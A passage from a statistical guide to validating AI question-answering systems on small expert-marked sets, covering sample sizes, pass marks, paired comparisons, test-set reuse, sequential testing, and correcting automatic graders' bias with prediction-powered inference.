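At an expected accuracy of 85%, this gives the numbers below. The hours assume that two experts each mark every item, at 15 minutes an item.

| Margin | Items | Experts' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 100 | 50 |
| 5 points | 196 | 98 |
| 3 points | 544 | 272 |
| 2 points | 1,225 | 613 |

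Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Narrowing it from 7 points to 5 takes another 48 hours, which may well be worthwhile, while narrowing it from 3 to 2 takes another 341. An organisation should first ask what it would do differently with the narrower interval. If it would deploy the system at any accuracy above 70%, then 85 out of 100 is already enough as far as sampling is concerned.

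The calculation needs a guess at the accuracy. A guess of 85% gives 196 items for a margin of 5 points, but if the system is right only 75% of the time, the margin will be about 6 points. An organisation with no idea what to expect can use 50%, which gives the largest number, 385 for a margin of 5 points. The standard formula gives too few items at very high accuracies. For a margin of 5 points at 95%, it gives 73, while Anglin's table, based on the Agresti-Coull interval, gives 93. At 85% the two figures are close, at 196 and 199.

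If the items are clustered, the organisation has to multiply the number of items by the design effect. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, a margin of 5 points needs about 430 items from 86 documents. Finding more documents and asking one question about each is usually cheaper, because 196 items would then be enough.

### What the interval leaves out

None of these intervals accounts for the experts' errors or for differences in how severely they mark. Under the earlier assumptions about severity, if two experts marked 1,225 items, the margin for a claim about specialists in general would still be about 7 points rather than 2.

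The intervals also ignore discarded items. Suppose the organisation drew 108 questions, discarded eight because the system timed out or the experts found the question unclear, and got 85 correct answers to the remaining 100. If users would have got no useful answer to any of the eight, the accuracy is 85 out of 108, or 79%, rather than 85%. The protocol should therefore state the rules for discarding items.

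A small change in how people choose the questions can change the result. Vollmer and colleagues measured how much access to the guideline improved the models' accuracy, which an automatic grader scored on a five-point scale. The gain was 0.64 points (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80) on the original 50 questions and 1.11 points (0.92 to 1.30) on 25 further questions taken from the recommendations in the same guideline. The two intervals don't overlap, so the new questions probably differed in kind from the original ones, and the first interval alone gave no reason to expect a gain that large.

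## Testing a pass mark or comparing two systems on a small set

An organisation usually validates a system to make a decision, such as whether to deploy it or which of two systems to buy. A set of 100 items can be enough when the system is far above the required accuracy or far better than the alternative. In closer cases the result is often inconclusive, and organisations that don't expect this tend to repeat the test until they get the answer they want.

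### Showing that accuracy exceeds 90%

Suppose a hospital will deploy a system only if its accuracy exceeds 90%. A score of 91 out of 100 is weak evidence of this, because a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% scores 91 or more about 45% of the time. The hospital therefore chooses an acceptable risk of approving an inadequate system, usually 5%, and sets the pass mark at the lowest score that a system with 90% accuracy would reach no more often than that.

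If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of exactly k wrong answers among 100 is C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 100. Adding up these chances from k = 0 gives 5.8% for five or fewer wrong answers and 2.4% for four or fewer. The pass mark is therefore 96 correct answers.

Many good systems will miss it. With a true accuracy of 95%, the chance of four or fewer wrong answers is only 44%. This is the power of the test, the chance that a system of a given accuracy will pass. For a power of 80%, the usual target, an approximate formula gives the number of items:

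n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05))² / (0.95 − 0.90)² = 183.

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a wrong approval, and 0.842 to the 80% power. With exact binomial probabilities, the smallest set that meets both requirements has 179 items and a pass mark of 168.

| True accuracy | Chance of 96 or more out of 100 | Chance of 168 or more out of 179 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 5% |
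| 92% | 9% | 22% |
| 95% | 44% | 81% |
| 97% | 82% | 99% |

Because the pass mark must be a whole number, adding a few items can reduce the power, which falls to 76% at 190 items. If the system's true accuracy is 92%, the hospital would need about 1,300 items to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy exceeds 90%.

These calculations treat the experts' marks as correct. If the experts instead accept 98% of right answers and catch 70% of wrong ones, a system with 90% accuracy passes the 100-item test 5.4% of the time instead of 2.4%, and a system with 95% accuracy passes 37% of the time instead of 44%.

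### A score of 92

A score of 92 out of 100 is not enough to pass, because a system with a true score of 90% would do at least as well about 32% of the time. It doesn't show that the system is inadequate either, since a system with a true score of 95% would get 92 or lower about 13% of the time. The Wilson interval for 92 out of 100 runs from 85% to 96%, so the required 90% is well inside it.

Showing that accuracy is below 90%, with the same 5% limit on the risk of error, would require a score of 84 or lower. With any score from 85 to 95, including the 85 in the running example, the hospital can't conclude that accuracy is above or below 90%. It should decide in advance what to do with such a score. It might keep the current arrangement, run a supervised pilot, or mark more items under a rule fixed beforehand.

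### Setting the pass mark by cost

The 5% limit is a convention and may not suit the decision. Suppose each candidate system is equally likely to be 90% accurate, which is too low, or 95% accurate, which is good enough.

| Pass mark out of 100 | 90% system approved | 95% system rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2% | 56% |
| 95 | 6% | 38% |
| 94 | 12% | 23% |
| 93 | 21% | 13% |
| 92 | 32% | 6% |

If approving the bad system and rejecting the good one are equally bad, a pass mark of 93 gives the lowest expected loss. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, 96 is best, and in this example it stays best for any ratio between about 5 and 11. An organisation that uses its system to find canteen menus has no reason to accept a ratio that high. A hospital might want a higher one, although rejecting a good system can also harm patients if staff go on using something worse.

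### Rare grave errors

A pass mark for accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so a system could score 96 out of 100 with four answers that would each injure someone. Dangerous answers therefore need a separate count and limit. Even if the limit is zero in 100, a system that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time will pass 37% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 100 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, or 300 dangerous answers if staff ask 10,000 questions a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones.

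Testing the questions where a grave error is possible is more practical. If 2% of a hospital's questions concern children's doses, testing 300 of these and finding no dangerous answers would put the dangerous error rate in that group below about 1%. Dangerous answers about children's doses would then make up less than about 2 in 10,000 of all the answers staff receive. This works only if someone has correctly identified where dangerous errors occur. If the hospital can't test 300 questions on a topic, it can send those questions to a pharmacist instead.

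### Putting two systems to the same questions

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and the same experts mark both sets of answers blind. A scores 85 and B scores 79.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| A wrong | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems were equally accurate, A and B would be equally likely to be the one that got each of these questions right. The probability of A getting 10 or more of the 14 right would then be 9.0%, and doubling this to allow for an equally large lead for B gives a p-value of 0.18. Two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the 6-point lead could easily be luck.

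*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model, gives the calculation as one line of Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`, where b and c are the numbers of items that only one system got right. The exact test gives slightly high p-values on small sets. Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.12 here.

The p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so the organisation also needs an interval. If A alone is right on b of n questions and B alone on c,

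standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is 3.7 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead is 6 plus or minus 7.2, or about −1 to 13 points. A may be much better than B or very slightly worse. For small sets Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of b and c and two to n, then applies the same formula. This gives an interval of −1.7 to 13.5 points.

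### Why pairing helps

If A and B had each answered a different 100 questions, the interval would have been 6 plus or minus 10.6 points, because one system might have drawn easier questions. When both answer the same questions, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. In this example, pairing cuts the number of questions needed for a given precision by a factor of about 2.2. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a median factor of 2.15 in real results from 40 comparisons of small open models.

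Two systems' separate confidence intervals depend only on their totals, and the same totals can come from very different patterns of answers. People often compare systems by checking whether these intervals overlap, which ignores those patterns. Here the Wilson intervals do overlap, at 77% to 91% for A and 70% to 86% for B.

| Only A right | Only B right | Exact p-value | 95% interval for A's lead |
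|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 to 11 points |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 | −1 to 13 points |
| 20 | 14 | 0.39 | −5 to 17 points |

A scores 85 and B scores 79 in every row, and their separate intervals overlap by the same amount in each, but the difference in the top row is statistically significant. That result depends on six questions, and if the experts had mismarked one of them, the p-value would have been above 0.05. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used the exact test on medical questions, warns that a significant comparison can rest on a handful of items.

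Two systems may differ on some questions only because their answers vary randomly from run to run. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran the same model, Opus 5, twice on 18 flawed engineering items. The model rejected 9 items on the first run and 8 on the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18, which could have been mistaken for differences between two systems.

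### How many questions a comparison needs

Kotawala gives the usual formula for planning a paired comparison. For 80% power at the 5% level,

number of questions = 7.85 × (share on which the systems differ − lead²) / lead².

If the systems differ on 14% of questions and one has a true lead of 6 points, this gives about 300 questions. With 100 questions, the exact test would detect that lead only a little more than a quarter of the time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises choosing the number of cases in advance to detect a clinically important difference, because a large enough sample can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

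Standard power calculators can lead users to test too few questions. Kotawala tried five formulas and tools on a comparison of 65% with 60%, which required 1,028 questions. Three of them gave a figure for unpaired samples. A user might naturally adjust that figure for pairing, which would reduce it to only 515.

Clustering can also matter more when comparing two systems than when scoring one. For two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, the formula gave 432 as the number of questions needed to compare them. That number rose to 13,621 when Kotawala allowed for the gap between the models coming mainly from particular subjects. For example, if system A beats system B only on pensions, adding more pension questions won't show which is better overall.

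### What paired Bayesian methods add

A p-value of 0.18 isn't the probability that the systems are equal, though many readers will take it that way. A paired Bayesian analysis, such as the one Bowyer and colleagues propose, gives the probability that A is more accurate than B. A simple version, which starts by treating every mix of the four outcomes in the table as equally plausible, puts this probability at 94%, and the probability that A leads by more than 3 points at 77%.

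The 94% is compatible with the p-value. If A and B cost the same and the organisation must choose one today, 94% is a good reason to choose A. If switching to A is expensive, the board may reasonably ask for stronger evidence. The probability also depends on the prior, and someone who expected the two systems to be nearly identical would get a lower figure.

In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian paired intervals they tried covered the true difference too rarely on small sets. Arawjo later simulated more methods and found that the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian one, at 92% against 89%. This favours Bonett-Price for the interval, but the Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one system is better than the other, which the Bonett-Price interval can't.

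### Comparing a system with people

A small test may miss a large difference between two sets of answers, so finding no significant difference does not show that they are equivalent. Organisations often wrongly conclude that it does when they want to show that a system is as good as the staff who answer questions now, and have experts mark both sets of answers blind.

Suppose staff answer 88 of 100 questions correctly and the system answers 85, including 9 that only the staff get right and 6 that only the system gets right. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.61), but its 95% interval runs from the system doing 10.6 points worse than staff to 4.6 points better.

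A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring evidence that the system isn't much worse. Before marking starts, the organisation sets a margin, the largest shortfall it would accept in return for advantages such as speed. The system passes if the whole 95% interval is better than that shortfall. With a margin of 5 points, this system doesn't pass, because it could be more than 10 points worse.

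If the system and the staff were equally accurate and differed on 15% of questions, an 80% chance of passing would take about 470 questions with a margin of 5 points, or about 120 with a margin of 10. The margin should depend on the harm that the extra wrong answers would do, even though a wider one needs fewer questions. Each new version should also be compared with the staff's answers rather than the previous version's. Otherwise, if each version is allowed to be 5 points worse than the last, the third could be 15 points below the staff.

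### Reusing the set until the system passes

Suppose a system answers 85 of its 100 test questions correctly, and the developers read the 15 failures, fix 11 of them and retest on the same questions. The system now scores 96 and passes, although its accuracy on new questions may still be about 85%.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of passing by luck, even if nobody looks at the failures. A system that is 90% accurate has a 2.4% chance of scoring at least 96 out of 100 on one fresh set, and a 21% chance of doing so at least once in ten fresh sets. Retests on the same questions are less independent, but keeping revisions because they raised the score also keeps some gains that were due to luck.

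The remedy is to hold back some of the questions. A team with 200 questions can use 100 for development as often as it likes, then test once on the other 100.

A team that has to test on the same set more than once can limit what each test reveals. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) proposes a scheme that returns only the decision to accept or reject a revision, with no scores or failed items. The scheme also divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the decisions that could arise. In a test, a language model revised a classification program over 200 rounds, with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. Every revision the scheme accepted was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted under other methods were not. The final programs were about as accurate as those from the best alternative methods.

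The scheme makes it hard for a revision to pass on a small set. By its formula, with one candidate per round and the whole allowance used for the test, a revision in the first round must fix at least seven answers and break none. If nothing has passed by the tenth round, a revision in that round must fix 13, which is most of the errors for a system that gets 15 answers out of 100 wrong.

Reuse may do less damage on very large sets. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites work that rebuilt two widely used image test sets and found accuracy 3% to 15% lower on the new versions. The drops came mostly from differences between the old and new images rather than from years of tuning on the old ones. Those sets had 10,000 images or more, so the result gives little reassurance to a team that has read all 15 of its failures on a small set.

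### Adding items until the result is significant

An organisation that finds a p-value of 0.18 may mark another 20 questions and test again. If it tests five times at evenly spaced points, with a 5% false-positive rate each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference at least once between two equally good systems. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a more extreme case, in which six equally good models answered 2,000 questions and the analyst checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods wrongly found differences between models in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with under 4% when the analyst checked once.

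A sequential rule fixed in advance allows an early stop without this risk. For the 90% requirement, the hospital could mark 100 items and approve the system if 97 or more are right. Otherwise, it marks another 100 and approves the system if at least 188 of the 200 are right. It can stop early if the first 100 contain 13 wrong answers, because 188 is then out of reach. Under this rule, a system that is right 90% of the time passes at most 4% of the time. One that is right 95% of the time passes about 80% of the time, including the quarter of all tests in which it passes after only 100 items.

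An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the analyst checks the results, which makes it useful when the number of checks can't be known in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) develops such a method for evaluations that stop as soon as the result is clear enough. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, an anytime-valid test made errors in only 1.6% of the monitored runs. These tests need more data, and Kotawala puts the requirement for the MMLU-Pro comparisons at a little over twice as many questions.

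A Bayesian result depends only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. Some Bayesians therefore object that these precautions are unnecessary, but the principle doesn't limit how often an organisation approves a bad system. If the hospital keeps adding items until the probability of adequate accuracy reaches 95%, a system exactly at the borderline will get more chances to pass by luck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the principle, but it aims to estimate accuracy precisely enough, and the reason for stopping matters less for that than for a pass mark.

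### Testing many criteria

If an organisation compares A and B on five independent criteria at the 5% level, two identical systems have a 23% chance of differing significantly on at least one. Holm's method reduces this to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, only the two smallest count as significant, since 0.03 exceeds 0.05/3.

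The adjustment has to cover every test, including unreported ones. *Calculation and rejection diverge* is a good model because its planned comparisons were written down before the main run, and it gives Holm-adjusted results both for the 28 planned tests and for all 40. Adjustment also reduces power. Kotawala estimates that allowing for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed, so it is better to name one main criterion in the protocol and treat the rest as exploratory.

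No adjustment for multiple testing is needed when a system must pass every criterion, because adding criteria makes a wrong approval less likely. However, it also makes a good system more likely to fail. A system with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only about a third of the time.

### Picking the best of several systems

Suppose five suppliers offer systems that are all exactly 85% accurate. If all five are tested on the same 100 questions, and their scores are as closely related as those of A and B, the highest score will average nearly 88%. The organisation loses nothing by choosing the system with that score, but the system will still be only 85% accurate in service. The best score also tends to overstate accuracy when a team tries many prompts and reports the highest result.

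Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 programming tasks, they estimated 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from the original, picked the winner on it, and measured how far that winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the excess down to account for the full set's larger size. To test this correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

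A buyer with new questions doesn't need the correction, because it can choose among the five systems on one set of 100 and measure the winner's accuracy on another. If only 100 questions exist, it can choose on 50 and measure on the other 50, which widens the margin of error to about 10 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats such splits many times and averages the results, which makes better use of a small set. But the average describes the procedure for choosing a system rather than the particular system the organisation deploys.

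## Adding an automatic grader to a small set of expert marks

An automatic grader can mark thousands of answers for less than experts charge for a hundred. But its marks may be biased, and marking more answers does not remove the bias. Suppose the organisation in the running example has its system answer 2,000 further questions from the same population, and a grader accepts 86% of the answers. The usual 95% interval for how often this grader accepts an answer is narrow, from 84.5% to 87.5%, but the system's accuracy may be well below that range if the grader is lenient.

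The organisation can do better by combining expert and grader marks. The experts mark a random 100 answers, and the grader marks those 100 and the 2,000 others. The analyst then uses the 100 answers marked by both to estimate the grader's bias and remove it.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Let Y be the experts' final mark on an answer and G the grader's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For every answer, Y = G + (Y − G), so across all answers

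accuracy = average of G + average of (Y − G).

The analyst estimates the first average from the 2,000 items, since it requires no expert marks, and the second, which corrects for bias, from the 100 shared items. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the resulting estimate is unbiased at any sample size and for any grader, as long as the shared items are a random sample.

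In the running example, the marks on the shared items are as follows.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 82 | 3 | 85 |
| Experts reject | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The grader accepts 3 more answers than the experts do, so the correction is −3 points and the estimate is 86% − 3% = 83%. Its variance has one part for each set of items:

variance = 0.86 × 0.14 / 2,000 + (0.09 − 0.03²) / 100 = 0.00006 + 0.00089 = 0.00095.

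In the second part, 0.09 is the share of items on which the experts and the grader disagree. The standard error is 3.1 points, so the margin is 6.0 points, compared with 7.0 from the expert marks alone. Without the grader, the experts would have to mark about 134 items to get the same precision. The grader therefore saves marking about 34 items, or 17 hours of the two experts' time.

Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 100 shared items. If the grader marked 20,000 other answers instead of 2,000, the margin would fall only to 5.9 points.

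### A tuned weight

The simple estimate counts the grader's marks in full, however unreliable they are. A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives them a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = experts' average on the 100 + λ × (grader's average on the 2,000 − grader's average on the 100).

A weight of 1 gives the simple estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight is the covariance of the expert and grader marks divided by the variance of the grader's marks, multiplied by the share of all items that only the grader marked. In this example, the best weight is (0.82 − 0.85 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.12) × 2,000/2,100, or 0.65. The estimate becomes 85% + 0.65 × (86% − 88%) = 83.7%, with a margin of 5.6 points.

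Chen and colleagues' analysis also gives a more intuitive way to reach the same figure. The experts accepted 82 of the 88 shared answers that the grader accepted (93%), and 3 of the 12 that it rejected (25%). Across all 2,100 items, the grader accepted 1,808 and rejected 292. Applying the experts' two acceptance rates to these totals gives 83.7%.

The gain is modest because few of the system's answers are wrong. When 85% are right, the experts' marks vary little, and nine disagreements are a lot relative to that variation. The table shows how many expert-marked items would be needed to match the precision of the combined estimate at other levels of accuracy, with nine disagreements in every row.

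| Share of answers the experts accept | Simple estimate | Tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 244 items | 278 items |
| 85% | 134 items | 158 items |
| 95% | 51 items | 102 items |

At 95%, the disagreements outnumber the wrong answers, so the simple estimate is less precise than the 100 expert marks alone. The tuned estimate gives the grader almost no weight, so it is no less precise than the expert marks.

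In practice the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same 100 items, so the real gain is a little smaller than the table shows. Arawjo adjusts the weight to make it more stable on small sets, and recommends at least 30 human-marked items for each system, with 15 as the minimum.

### Correcting by the grader's error rates

The analyst can instead use the formula that corrected for the experts' own errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both sets of items. In the running example, the grader accepts 82 of the 85 right answers (96.5%) and rejects 9 of the 15 wrong ones (60%). The corrected accuracy is (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.965 + 0.60 − 1) = 81.5%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 91%.

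This interval is wider than the 77% to 91% from the expert marks alone. The formula depends on the share of wrong answers the grader catches, estimated here from only 15 answers, and it doesn't directly use the experts' acceptance rate of 85 in a random sample of 100. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction has a higher variance than the simple prediction-powered estimate unless the grader is perfect.

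Both papers tested how often their intervals contained the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 machine-marked items and 200 that people had also marked. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. An interval from the grader's marks alone almost never contained it at most of those accuracies.

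Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 answers, of which people marked about 20, 100 or 200. All the corrected methods came close to their stated 90% coverage, but the error-rate intervals were often wider than necessary with few human marks. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, the error-rate intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned intervals.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With 41 to 49 human votes for each pair of models, the tuned 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the error-rate intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The ordinary formula, applied to those votes alone, would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. Adding the graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, therefore seems not to have made the estimates more precise.

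Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction works better than using the same expert time for ordinary marking. If 85% of a system's answers are right, their condition requires the grader to correctly identify about 91% of the right answers and about 91% of the wrong ones. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

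The one real advantage of the error-rate method is that it works even when the expert-marked items have a different share of right answers from the rest. Suppose the organisation gives the experts 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, to learn more about the grader's mistakes. The same grader would accept about 68 of these 100 answers, 18 more than are right, so the simple estimate would subtract 18 points and give an accuracy of 68%. The error-rate method would still give about 81.5%.

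The correction requires the grader to make errors at the same rates in both sets, which may not hold if the sets contain different systems' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two small models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler scored graders by adding the share of right answers accepted to the share of wrong ones caught and subtracting one, so 0 is no better than guessing. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one of the corrected comparisons favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. An organisation comparing two systems therefore needs expert marks on answers from both.

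### How good the grader has to be

Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert-marked items that a tuned estimate is worth:

effective items = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of expert-marked items, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the experts' marks and the grader's. In the running example ρ² is 0.385, which gives the 158 in the table. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of items by about half, and regards a grader below 0.2 as not worth using. For right-or-wrong marks, these correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The gains rise steeply with better graders. If the grader disagreed with the experts on only four of the 100 items, two in each direction, the same marks would be worth about 310 items.

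An automatic grader's marks still need correcting when they agree closely with human marks. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, yet tests on its raw marks found a difference between two equally good conditions about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In an invented example, a grader that favoured long answers scored a plain-writing version of a system 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale. Its scores agreed well with human scores (intraclass correlation 0.83), but correcting them with 15 human-scored items per version put the plain version 1.43 points ahead.

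### How closely graders match experts

Early results for specialist subjects were discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to 25 instructions in their field. Model judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%, where chance would give 50%. The models are now well out of date. Some of the gap may also reflect disagreement among the experts, since the professionals in *GDPval* agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a similar task.

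HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes a larger check. It contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, such as a fact that a good answer should include or advice it should avoid. The grader, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the data for checking the grader contain 60,896 marks by physicians on 29,511 responses, covering 34 criteria that many conversations share.

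HealthBench measures agreement with macro-F1, which for two raters is the average of their agreement on acceptances and their agreement on rejections. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses the same measure because it is less sensitive than raw agreement to an uneven mix of marks. In the running example, a grader that approved every answer would agree with the experts on 85% of items but have a macro-F1 of only 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the actual grader.

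GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. These figures mean little unless we know how well physicians agree with each other. On 52 of the cases, *JHealthBench-L* found a macro-F1 of 0.728 among physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 for the graders it tried. As part of its method, *LiveMedBench* (2026) measures both the agreement between two physicians on 50 cases and the grader's agreement with them.

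However, graders and experts must be compared against the same marks. *JHealthBench-L* found a macro-F1 of 0.756 between its two physicians on its own Japanese criteria, and uses that as the reference line for graders. Against the adjudicated marks, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, partly because adjudication drew on their own marks. A grader that scores 0.76 against the adjudicated marks therefore reaches the reference line but still scores lower than either physician.

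*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each of three senior physicians with the other two, and having a fourth decide where those two disagree. It accepts the grader if the grader's macro-F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if the grader's 95% interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller set, because the interval is wider.

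### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and colleagues, presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it matches or beats at least half of the people. The test needs at least three experts, because with only two, each comparison would rely on a single person's marks.

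The test needs only a modest number of items, but the same people must mark all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, so it suits designs where experts divide the items among themselves. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human marks for each, and replaces one of those marks with the model's. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully worse than agreement within the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

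A model that passes either test behaves much like another panel member, but its average may be biased, so an accuracy estimate still needs the correction.

### Three recent checks

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the model Sabiá-4 to mark answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against short lists of criteria. Two people checked 200 of its marks. They agreed with each other on 94.5%, while one agreed with the grader on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. In most of its errors, the grader marked a criterion as met when the people did not. Santos and colleagues consider this leniency the better kind of error for ranking models. But it raises every accuracy figure, and it leaves the ranking unchanged only if the grader is about equally lenient with every model.

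In *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 100 of GPT-5.2's verdicts on answers about unusual medical cases and agreed with 93%. The paper reports a Wilson interval of 85.6% to 96.9%, though the formula gives 86.3% to 96.6% for 93 out of 100, a negligible difference. Few grader checks report an interval, and this one shows that the grader could be wrong on about 3% to 14% of answers. As in *RobustMAD*, the physicians could see the verdicts they were judging, which may have raised agreement. The paper also notes that people agree with each other only about 81% of the time on MT-Bench, a general chatbot test, but that is weak evidence of how often physicians would agree on these cases.

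More recent models can come close to experts even on technical judgements. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with specialists who appraised 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano to a group of three experts did not significantly change the group's agreement. Two Gemini models were more lenient about whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The comparison may miss small differences, because half of the rater pairs in each enlarged group consisted of two experts.

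### How the correction can fail

The first common mistake is to tune the grader on the same items used to check it. Suppose a team rewrites the grader's instructions until the grader disagrees with the experts on only two of the 100 answers, one in each direction, but it is still as lenient as before on new answers. The correction falls to zero, and the team reports 86% plus or minus 3.2 points instead of 83% plus or minus 6.0. Arawjo advises tuning on separate items and counts even informal adjustments to the instructions as tuning. Santos and colleagues developed their grader's instructions by studying its disagreements with human marks. If those marks included any of the 200 used in the final check, the reported agreement is too high.

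Another mistake is to choose the experts' items by the grader's verdict. Suppose experts check 50 answers the grader accepted and 50 it rejected. At the rates in the running example, they would accept about 47 of the first group and 12 or 13 of the second, for a total of about 59 compared with the grader's 50. The simple estimate would then add 9 points to the grader's 86% and give 95%. Reweighting the two groups as in a stratified sample corrects the estimate to about 84%. Reweighting cannot correct it if the experts check only rejected answers.

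A grader may also be related to the system it marks. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria for *BLUEX v2*, marked the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. In *When Cases Get Rare*, GPT-5.2 was both the grader and the highest-scoring model. A related grader may make the same mistakes as the system and accept its wrong answers. If the experts have marked a random sample of that system's answers, the correction accounts for this, but the interval is wider. The risk is greater when the organisation compares the system with a rival and corrects both scores by the same amount. To address this, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the main grader comes from the same developer as the model.

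Finally, the supplier may update the grader's model after it has marked the 100 shared answers but before it marks the other 2,000. The correction would then be based on the old version's errors and might not suit the new one. The organisation should use one version of the grader, with the same instructions, to mark all the answers in a single run. If an update is unavoidable, the new version has to mark all 2,100 answers, but the experts' marks remain valid because the answers are the same.

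## Reporting the results and their confidence intervals

To interpret a score of "85 out of 100", a reader needs to know how the organisation chose the questions, who marked the answers and how it resolved disagreements between them, because each of these can change the result by several points. Published research often omits these details, and internal reports are unlikely to be better.

### What studies report

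Mei and colleagues checked 284 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025 conferences for 20 details that another team would need to understand or repeat a human evaluation. They expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of these. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer, and only five reported more than 13.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
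| Number of items marked | 85% |
| Number of people marking | 77% |
| Instructions to the markers | about 50% |
| Agreement between markers | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | about 30% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Any statistical metric | 9% |

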